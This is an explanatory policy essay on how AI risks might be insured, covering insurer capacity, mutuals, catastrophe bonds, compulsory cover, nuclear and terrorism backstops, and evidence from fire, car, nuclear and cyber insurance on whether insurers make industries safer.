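The developers of widely used models also struggle to insure themselves. According to CSIS, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Three claims the size of Wolf River Electric's $110 million case against Google would exhaust that cover.

CSIS gives no figure for Anthropic's cover. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. The $1.5 billion settlement is five times OpenAI's reported cover. CSIS estimates that the companies' exposure is roughly ten times the available insurance, though that ratio depends on how courts decide open cases.

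Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers are not yet willing to commit enough money to cover model providers. He thinks they could afford one very large loss at one company, but not a provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer that covered both OpenAI and its business customers could pay twice for the same bad update.

### Captives, mutuals and catastrophe bonds

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and platform risks. But CSIS describes a captive as a partition in the company's balance sheet, and a captive doesn't help a retailer that cannot insure its AI agent.

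A company can self-insure if it is rich enough. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, note that BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and still paid enormous damages. Few companies that build agents could pay that much without insurance.

Shipowners have long used *mutuals*, insurers owned by their policyholders, to cover oil spills and other harm to others. Many hospitals share malpractice risks in a similar way. Faure and Li explain that these arrangements tend to appear where outside insurers lack information. The members understand the work, and each has a reason to watch the others because it shares their losses.

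Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer for the leading AI developers, which could also pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund. Its main drawback is that it would have few members. If members are equal and their losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss is 10% of a single member's with 100 members, but 41% with six. Members would also have to reveal their weaknesses to their closest competitors, or at least to inspectors those competitors help pay.

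*Catastrophe bonds* bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Suppose an insurer raises $200 million from investors for three years and places it in a trust. Each year, the investors earn normal interest plus an extra 8%, or $16 million. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the insurer keeps the $200 million to pay claims. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the insurer pays $16 million a year for protection that pays out an average of $4 million a year.

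Such prices help explain why these bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Investors in hurricane bonds accept a lower return because hurricanes have little effect on the rest of their portfolios. An AI catastrophe, however, could cause investors to lose their bond and much of the value of their shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the launch of ChatGPT.

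### Should insurance be compulsory?

All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company with few assets to lose has little reason to join one. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets runs a 1% annual risk of causing $500 million of harm. A precaution that costs $2 million would halve the risk, saving society $2.5 million a year on average. But the developer can lose only its $50 million, so the precaution saves it $250,000 a year. It won't buy the precaution, and if the accident happens, the victims will recover at most a tenth of their losses.

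Compulsory insurance for the full $500 million could solve both problems. Victims would be paid, and the developer would save $2.5 million in premiums by taking the precaution, if the insurer could check that the precaution was taken and adjust the price. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, following the example of nuclear power. The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI in 2020.

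Faure and Li accept the argument about poor companies but object that "high-risk" is the wrong test. Hiring software counts as high-risk because it can treat people unfairly, but one unfair rejection is unlikely to bankrupt an employer. They would require insurance only where there is evidence that an activity could cause more damage than the responsible company can pay for.

Faure and Li also warn that if a company cannot operate without a policy, insurers in effect decide which AI systems may exist. Policy limits are now $25 million to $50 million, so requiring $500 million of cover would shut down most of the companies the rule applied to. Faure and Li would therefore accept bank guarantees, captives or mutuals as well as insurance.

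The design could follow car insurance, where the duty to insure attaches to the vehicle and an injured person can claim directly from its insurer. The insurer may then recover money from a manufacturer that was at fault. A similar rule for the refund agent would let the shopper whose house burned down claim from one insurer, without having to find out whether the retailer, the software company or the model's maker caused the bad advice.

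### What the nuclear law promises

Compulsory insurance covers losses only up to the required amount. Governments have sometimes provided a *backstop*, a promise to pay what private insurers cannot. American discussions of a backstop for AI usually start with the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because utilities would not build nuclear plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them.

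Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover for nuclear accidents, with about $500 million from private insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry, and the rest from the government. The government layer is less certain than this suggests, and the $13 billion figure is out of date. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private cover for each reactor site. If an accident exceeds that cover, licensees pay up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion. With a surcharge that the law allows, the total exceeds $16 billion.

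The industry layer is unusual because operators keep most of the money until it is needed. The statute's "retrospective rating plan" defers most or all of the premium until claims exceed the first layer or seem likely to. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, private insurance would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner would owe about $47 million, however well it had run its own plant, so every operator has a reason to care about the others' safety.

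The law sets aside no money for losses above the two layers. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, Congress must review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public in full, which may include spending federal funds. A federal court approves a plan for dividing the available money. After a $50 billion accident, the victims would have about $16 billion and a strong political claim to the other $34 billion. The original Act included a fixed $500 million federal layer, but the industry's payments had replaced it by the early 1980s.

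Operators owe nothing above the cap, so critics call the Act a subsidy that spares them the full cost of a major accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress still extended the Act in 2024 by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

### Two answers to terrorism

Britain and the United States created backstops for terrorism insurance after insurers withdrew. Pool Re, a British mutual, was founded in 1993 after Irish Republican Army bombings in the City of London, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. CSIS notes that both schemes can now apply to some digital attacks. Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, and the American programme covers cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism.

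| | Pool Re | US terrorism programme |
|---|---|---|
| First payer | The property insurer, up to a fixed amount | The insurer, up to 20% of its relevant annual premiums |
| Next payer | A fund built from insurers' premiums | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
| If the money runs out | The Treasury lends to the pool | No federal promise above $100 billion a year |
| Charge in advance | Yes | No |

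An American insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and a $1 billion terrorism loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remainder, or $360 million in all. The government would pay $640 million and could recover some of it later through surcharges on business policies. In Britain, insurers pay for the protection before an attack.

Trout and colleagues consider the American programme a straightforward subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS first calls its own AI proposal "TRIA-style", after the terrorism act, but later accepts this criticism and recommends layers like those in nuclear power. The nuclear model seems better because the companies that create the risk pay before taxpayers do.

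### A backstop for AI

Trout and colleagues sketch a version in which ordinary insurers cover losses first, followed by a developers' mutual, perhaps with some catastrophe bonds, and the government covers the largest losses. In return, the government could demand security measures, disclosure and contributions to the cost. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private tester could produce. CSIS describes the plan as having a private layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues call the proportions in their diagram illustrative.

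A pool of that size would be a heavy burden for so few companies. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion, about 16 times what an owner owes for one reactor. CSIS adds that reactors are in known places and have one regulator, while businesses in every industry have built AI into their work. A nuclear accident harms one region, but a bad model update could cause small losses for thousands of companies in dozens of countries.

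That makes it hard to define the event that releases the money. A dispute between the drug company Merck and its property insurers shows how much a definition can matter. The NotPetya cyberattack spread through Merck's computers in 2017, and Western governments blamed Russia. The insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

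CSIS sensibly concludes that an AI law should name the kinds of model failure it covers, the total loss required and the official who certifies the event. All three would still be hard to apply. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion and 10,000 retailers report losses from a faulty update. Claims might total $700 million after six months and $1.3 billion after three years. Some of the retailers would have lost money because of badly written instructions, and the official would have to decide whether to count those losses. The decision would come too late for a shop that needs money in the first month.

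If the government reinsures private AI policies, as the United States does for terrorism, the reinsurance will cover failures of a shared model only if those policies do. The American terrorism law avoids this problem by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover. Government reinsurance for AI would probably need the same rule.

### China's technology insurance

China is making policy on AI insurance before a crisis. CSIS reports that the government issued 20 guidelines on "sci-tech insurance" on 2 March 2026. The guidelines name AI as a priority alongside chips, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and several other fields, and ask insurers to act as "an economic shock absorber and social stabilizer". The pilot regions are the Beijing area, the Shanghai area and the Greater Bay Area in the south.

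The guidelines also call for a national system of risk reserves. A reserve is money set aside in good years to pay for losses in bad ones, which is what the insurer with 10,000 identical agents needs. It does not make the losses less correlated, and it helps little if the catastrophe comes before the reserve is full. CSIS does not say how large the reserves will be or who will pay into them.

Little is known about the results. Technology premiums reportedly grew about six times as fast in 2025 as the insurance industry overall, which grew 7.4%, but that growth came before the guidelines. Premiums also measure only what customers paid, and CSIS has no figures for AI claims paid out. Its statement that Chinese companies face no squeeze like the American one therefore goes further than the evidence. State-controlled insurers can offer more cover when the government asks, but if they charge too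 little for it, the state will bear the losses later.

### Are backstops worth the risk?

Supporters want governments to act early because insurers tend to withdraw after a disaster, when businesses most need them. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, some builders and airlines could not get the cover that their lenders required. Trout and colleagues fear a similar shortage of cover after an AI catastrophe, and suggest that $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years.

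The precedent they cite suggests a smaller figure. In today's money, they put the direct loss of life and property in 2001 at $56 billion and the total economic cost at about $150 billion, less than three times as much. In their AI scenario, the total cost would have to be at least 20 times the direct loss. An AI crash could spread further because so much of the stock market now depends on AI, but this is a reason to worry about share prices as much as about insurance.

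The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard. A developer that pays for the first $15 billion of any accident has a strong reason to prevent a $10 billion one, but little extra reason to stop it from growing to $100 billion. CSIS says a backstop that never pays would cost nothing, but this overlooks the risks developers might take because they have it.

Trout and colleagues reply that the government already provides an unspoken guarantee because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. On that view, a written backstop is better because the government can set conditions and charge for it beforehand. The reply is convincing only if officials enforce the conditions. CSIS would prepare the law now but hold back the guarantee until there are enough loss data to design it. That seems prudent, although data on everyday failures will be of little help in understanding the largest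 ones.

Tran asks whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI. Governments that support vaccine makers or nuclear plants get public health or electricity in return, while the public benefit of many AI products is less clear. A national scheme is also poorly suited to harm that crosses borders. If an American model failed in shops and hospitals worldwide, a US fund might pay only American victims, leaving others to rely on countries that have neither the developers nor much insurance.

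Some harms are too large for any of these funds. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion, more than 600 times the money available under the Price-Anderson Act. Some experts fear that AI could help terrorists cause a comparable pandemic, or that people could lose control of advanced systems. Insurance could not compensate anyone if that led to human extinction.

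Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses, because after a catastrophe there might be no company left to sue or no one left to sue it. If a developer's carelessness created a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe but caused only $10 million of actual damage, a court could add punitive damages that reflect the expected loss of $10 billion. This would give the developer a reason to avoid risks of damage that it could never pay for. But other scholars want to limit punitive damages because they make liability harder to insure. A jury would also have to estimate the expected loss from a disaster that did not happen.

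## Whether insurance has made other industries safer

Weil's proposal relies on juries to punish developers for disasters that did not happen. Insurers have a more routine reason to care about such risks, because they lose money when their customers have accidents. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" therefore expect insurers to set safety conditions, inspect the businesses they insure, charge careful customers less and pay for safety research.

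The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made an influential version of this argument in 2012. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they believe insurers have two advantages over government regulators: insurers are experts at sorting information about risk, and competition gives them a reason to reduce it.

The claim has to allow for moral hazard. If the retailer raises its refund cap after buying insurance and the insurer makes it lower the cap again, the insurer has only undone a problem that its own policy created. Trout therefore asks whether there is less harm with insurance than there would be with lawsuits, markets and self-interest but no insurance.

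Insurance can make customers safer when their own incentives are too weak. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours. Suppose a fire-resistant roof costs $10,000 and over its lifetime prevents $7,000 of expected damage to the house and $6,000 to the houses around it. The owner has no financial reason to buy it. An insurer that covers the whole street would save $13,000, so it could pay for the roof and still gain. An insurer that covers the house and only a quarter of the neighbouring property would save $8,500, so it would not pay for the roof.

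For insurance to make an industry safer, the insurer must bear enough of the losses, so the policy cannot exclude them or have a low limit. The insurer must also be able to see how careful its customers are and set premiums or conditions accordingly. Competition must not force it to drop those conditions, which could happen if customers who dislike inspections move to an insurer that does not inspect.

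### Fire laboratories and town scores

Trout's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* credits Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer building. An insurer that refuses to cover wooden houses immediately reduces its own claims, but the city becomes safer only if owners rebuild in brick. Most of the later examples also leave it unclear whether insurance reduced the overall harm or only the insurers' claims.

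Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the new danger of electrical fires. Insurers and shops came to expect its mark on electrical goods, and the North American electrical codes now require some products to be approved by a similar testing laboratory. In 1896, according to CSIS, fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts model safety codes. These codes have no legal force until governments adopt them.

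Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the circuit breaker the laboratory studied in 1995 could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Because the code applies mainly to new buildings, other improvements in wiring and appliances probably explain part of the fall. The insurers' role was also indirect, since they no longer fund the laboratory, which wrote its 1995 study for the Commission, a government agency.

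Insurers also grade whole towns. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the standard AI exclusions, scores a community's fire services from 0 to 105.5 based on its emergency communications, its water supply, and its fire department's equipment and training. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. A better fire score lowers property premiums, which can save taxpayers more than the improvements cost. If a town of 20,000 homes spends $1.2 million a year on a new fire station and the average premium falls by $75, residents save $1.5 million a year in premiums, without counting any reduction in fire damage.

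Trout and colleagues say the discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite an estimate that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That estimate is good evidence that the codes work, but not that the schedules do. To test the schedules, researchers would have to compare towns whose scores affected premiums with similar towns whose scores did not. CSIS says state and local governments almost always adopt the model codes because insurers reward enforcement, but those governments also answer to voters who fear fires.

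### Cars and workplaces

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. The ratings improve safety more by influencing what people buy than through insurance policies. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, and regulators can then raise the legal minimum because many cars already exceed it. The Institute responds by making its tests harder.

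According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They attribute much of the difference to design changes prompted by the Institute's ratings. The figure covers only cars that rolled over, so safer roads and fewer drunk drivers can explain little of it. However, the federal government also tightened its roof-strength rule in 2009.

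Trout and colleagues also credit insurers with contributing to the 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. This is much weaker evidence, because seat belts, better roads and faster emergency care also arrived during the century, and the Institute existed for less than half of it.

Ordinary car insurance may even have made driving more dangerous. Trout cites a study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers bought insurance. A more recent American study examined drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitoring started. This study is some of the best evidence for the theory because it separates the effect of monitoring from the care these drivers already took.

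In the 1910s, American states began requiring employers to pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault and to carry insurance. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. The law deserves much of the credit, since an insurer has little reason to prevent injuries that its customer does not have to pay for. Machinery also improved during those years. The inspectors' effect cannot be determined from the national figures, because there is no comparison group of similar factories that insurers did not inspect.

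### Nuclear plants and fuel tanks

American Nuclear Insurers comes closest to the private inspector that the theory describes. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each premium based on the findings. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' premiums can differ by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports. Plant owners cannot switch to a more lenient insurer, because the law requires them to carry liability cover and American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on it.

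Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident about every four years, and the report's implies one about every 210 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

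But accurate pricing does not by itself prevent accidents. Serious incidents at nuclear plants have become more than ten times rarer, but the government tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators began to inspect one another, which could also explain the drop. Trout notes that the insurers' ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and the operators' safety index. The insurers' engineers evidently notice real differences between plants, but they may mostly confirm what others have already found.

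Evidence on pollution is mixed. Trout cites studies in which insurance appears to reduce severe pollution, such as oil spills, but sometimes to increase small, frequent pollution. In one of these studies, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after one state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. Because the study compares a public fund with private insurance, it shows that risk-based prices can encourage care, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

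### What cyber insurers were supposed to do

Cyber insurance is closer to AI insurance than any of these examples, and its record is less encouraging. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Many of those people sued, and insurers began to offer companies cover for the costs. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials expected insurers to use claims to learn which defences worked, then reward customers for using them.

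Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that insurance did not make companies safer from cyberattacks. Companies did not report many incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims did not predict future ones well. Insurers relied on questionnaires because most lacked the expertise for thorough checks, and those competing for a growing market were reluctant to spend money on them.

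Most insurers ended up setting prices by revenue and industry, so a retailer that spent $50,000 on better security would pay about the same premium as a careless competitor of the same size. Ransomware claims then took insurers by surprise in 2019 and 2020, and premiums rose sharply. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, Congress passed a law to have the government itself collect reports of serious cyber incidents.

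Cyber insurers also had limited reason to pay for prevention. According to Trout and colleagues, insurance covers only 28% of a business's losses in the average breach, and insurers pass half of their premiums to reinsurers. If reinsurers pay half of the claims, a measure that prevents $100,000 of damage saves the insurer about $14,000 and the business $72,000, so the business has a much stronger incentive to pay for it.

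Ransomware gangs may also prefer victims whose insurers will help pay the ransom. Fire insurers mostly avoid this problem because most fires are not set by criminals choosing a target.

The best evidence on the other side is the spread of multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard after the 2010s. Trout and colleagues think insurers acted too late, and that requiring it earlier might have reduced the surge in ransomware. They also say cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. This is hard to reconcile with Schwarcz and Wolff's account unless few customers qualify for large discounts.

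Trout adds that even crude premiums rise with the size of a business, so they discourage some risky activity. But they do not reward care. He also reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously, which should reduce their reliance on questionnaires.

Recent price competition may weaken insurers' influence again, because an insurer that is cutting prices to keep its customers is in a poor position to demand expensive safeguards. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American cyber premiums fell by 7% in 2024 while the number of policies hardly changed, so the average policy became about 7% cheaper. FDD concludes that cyber insurance is failing to improve security behaviour.

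### Better insurers or better customers?

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because some cyber insurers do much better than others. They compare *loss ratios* (claims as a share of premiums) for the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios were consistently more than 20% below the market average. Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware spread, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers grew from 53 to 74 percentage points. They conclude that careful underwriting, compulsory safeguards and security advice reduced claims.

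The loss ratio is a poor measure of customers' security, however. An insurer can lower it by raising prices or excluding ransomware, without anyone becoming safer. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, the whole market's loss ratio was 32.4%, but that mainly shows insurers had charged enough for the risks they covered.

Chance also matters, because Trout and colleagues sort insurers by their results. If 20 insurers were equally good, with an expected loss ratio of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the luckiest five would average about 32%, or 36% below the market. The wider gap in 2020 is not strong evidence either. A 40% rise in every insurer's ratio would have widened the gap from 53 to 74 points, even with no difference in how well they helped their customers.

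A second comparison, from Germany, is more useful because it measures customers' losses. Insured businesses' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250%. Trout and colleagues take the figures from a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance.

Selection could produce this result too. Suppose careful firms lose €20,000 a year on average and careless ones €100,000, and half of the insured firms are careless. The average insured loss is €60,000. Over four years, attacks become more frequent and every firm's expected loss grows by 250%, to 3.5 times its original level. Meanwhile, the insurer rejects careless firms until they make up only one customer in nine. The average insured loss is now about €101,000, 69% higher than at the start. Insured firms appear to have done much better than the rest of the economy, although no firm has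 improved its security.

The same policy would lower the insurer's loss ratio, and a rival that accepted the rejected firms would do badly. Selection could therefore explain both findings by Trout and colleagues, even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that insurers did little to improve security.

Rejecting customers can still be useful, because a software company that needs insurance to win contracts may fix its security to get a policy. The German averages don't show whether companies did this or simply lost their cover. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same companies before and after they bought insurance, as the study of monitored drivers did with drivers. Cyber insurers have probably spread a few visible safeguards, but nobody has shown that they made their customers much safer overall.

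### The case against private regulators

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Trout discusses, doubt the theory in industries well beyond cybersecurity. They point out that an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a competitor, which can offer lower premiums because it did not pay for the improvements. They also regard deductibles as an absence of insurance rather than a way to regulate through it. Trout replies that small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size suggests.

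A liability insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Research cited by Trout found that employment insurers mainly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than help them build healthier workplaces. Another study found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct.

Negligence law can further weaken insurers' incentive to fund safety research, because courts treat common practice as evidence of care. If a dominant insurer paid for research that led to a better safeguard, all its customers without the safeguard would look careless. Trout therefore favours stricter liability, which depends less on what competitors do.

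CSIS also objects, on more political grounds, that private insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider public interests beyond their own losses. It replies that laws have often been impossible to pass or out of date by the time they took effect. This is a good argument for using insurance where nothing else exists, but it does not show that insurers regulate safety well.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm most reliably when they are specialised or owned by their customers, and when they cover rare, severe accidents under clear liability rules. He says even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers are valuable. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests without waiting for insurers. Trout also supports transparency rules, including California's 2025 law on frontier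 AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that this law requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards and does not focus on liability. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much insurance would add to such rules.

### Which conditions AI insurance meets

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Cyber insurance | AI agents in 2026 |
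|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer bears large losses | Yes, up to $500 million per site | Only a small share | Some policies exclude AI, and special ones reach about $50 million |
| Insurer can see how careful customers are | Engineers inspect plants | Mostly questionnaires, with more scanning recently | Tests are possible, but insurers see little of daily use |
| Price depends on care | Yes, with differences of up to about 40% | Sometimes | Some insurers use test results |
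| Customers cannot easily avoid conditions | Cover is compulsory and one insurer provides it | Many insurers compete | Several insurers compete, and cover is mostly voluntary |

AI insurers have a clear advantage over nuclear insurers because, as Trout notes, testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, while nobody can test a working reactor by pushing it towards a meltdown. But tests every three months do not show how the refund agent behaves in between.

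Trout and colleagues want model providers to send insurers regular data on how customers use their systems. The data could include the model version, whether content filters are on, how often the provider blocks requests and which tools the agent uses. An insurer might then notice that the agent had begun paying twice as many refunds as usual. Trout and colleagues say insurers should start building these partnerships with providers now. The retailer would still have to agree to share its data.

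Some insurers have begun to set conditions for cover. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, ask structured questions about AI governance before offering it. This is a sensible start, but questionnaires were also the weak point of cyber insurance.

The retailer's policy is probably too small to attract more attention. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of insurers' effort. The largest special AI policies have limits of about half that, and a shop would normally buy much less. Trout also expects new insurers to be tempted to charge too little, because they want customers and claims data quickly.

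He proposes recreating some of the conditions of nuclear insurance for the few leading AI developers. Governments would require each of them to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophic risks and would not let them use their own captive insurers. He hopes this would push them to form a mutual with its own safety experts. He thinks a broader requirement, for many companies to carry about $100 million of cover each, would achieve little because insurers would spread their effort too thinly. The refund agent would remain in the ordinary insurance market, where the record of cyber insurance is a better guide than that of nuclear insurance.
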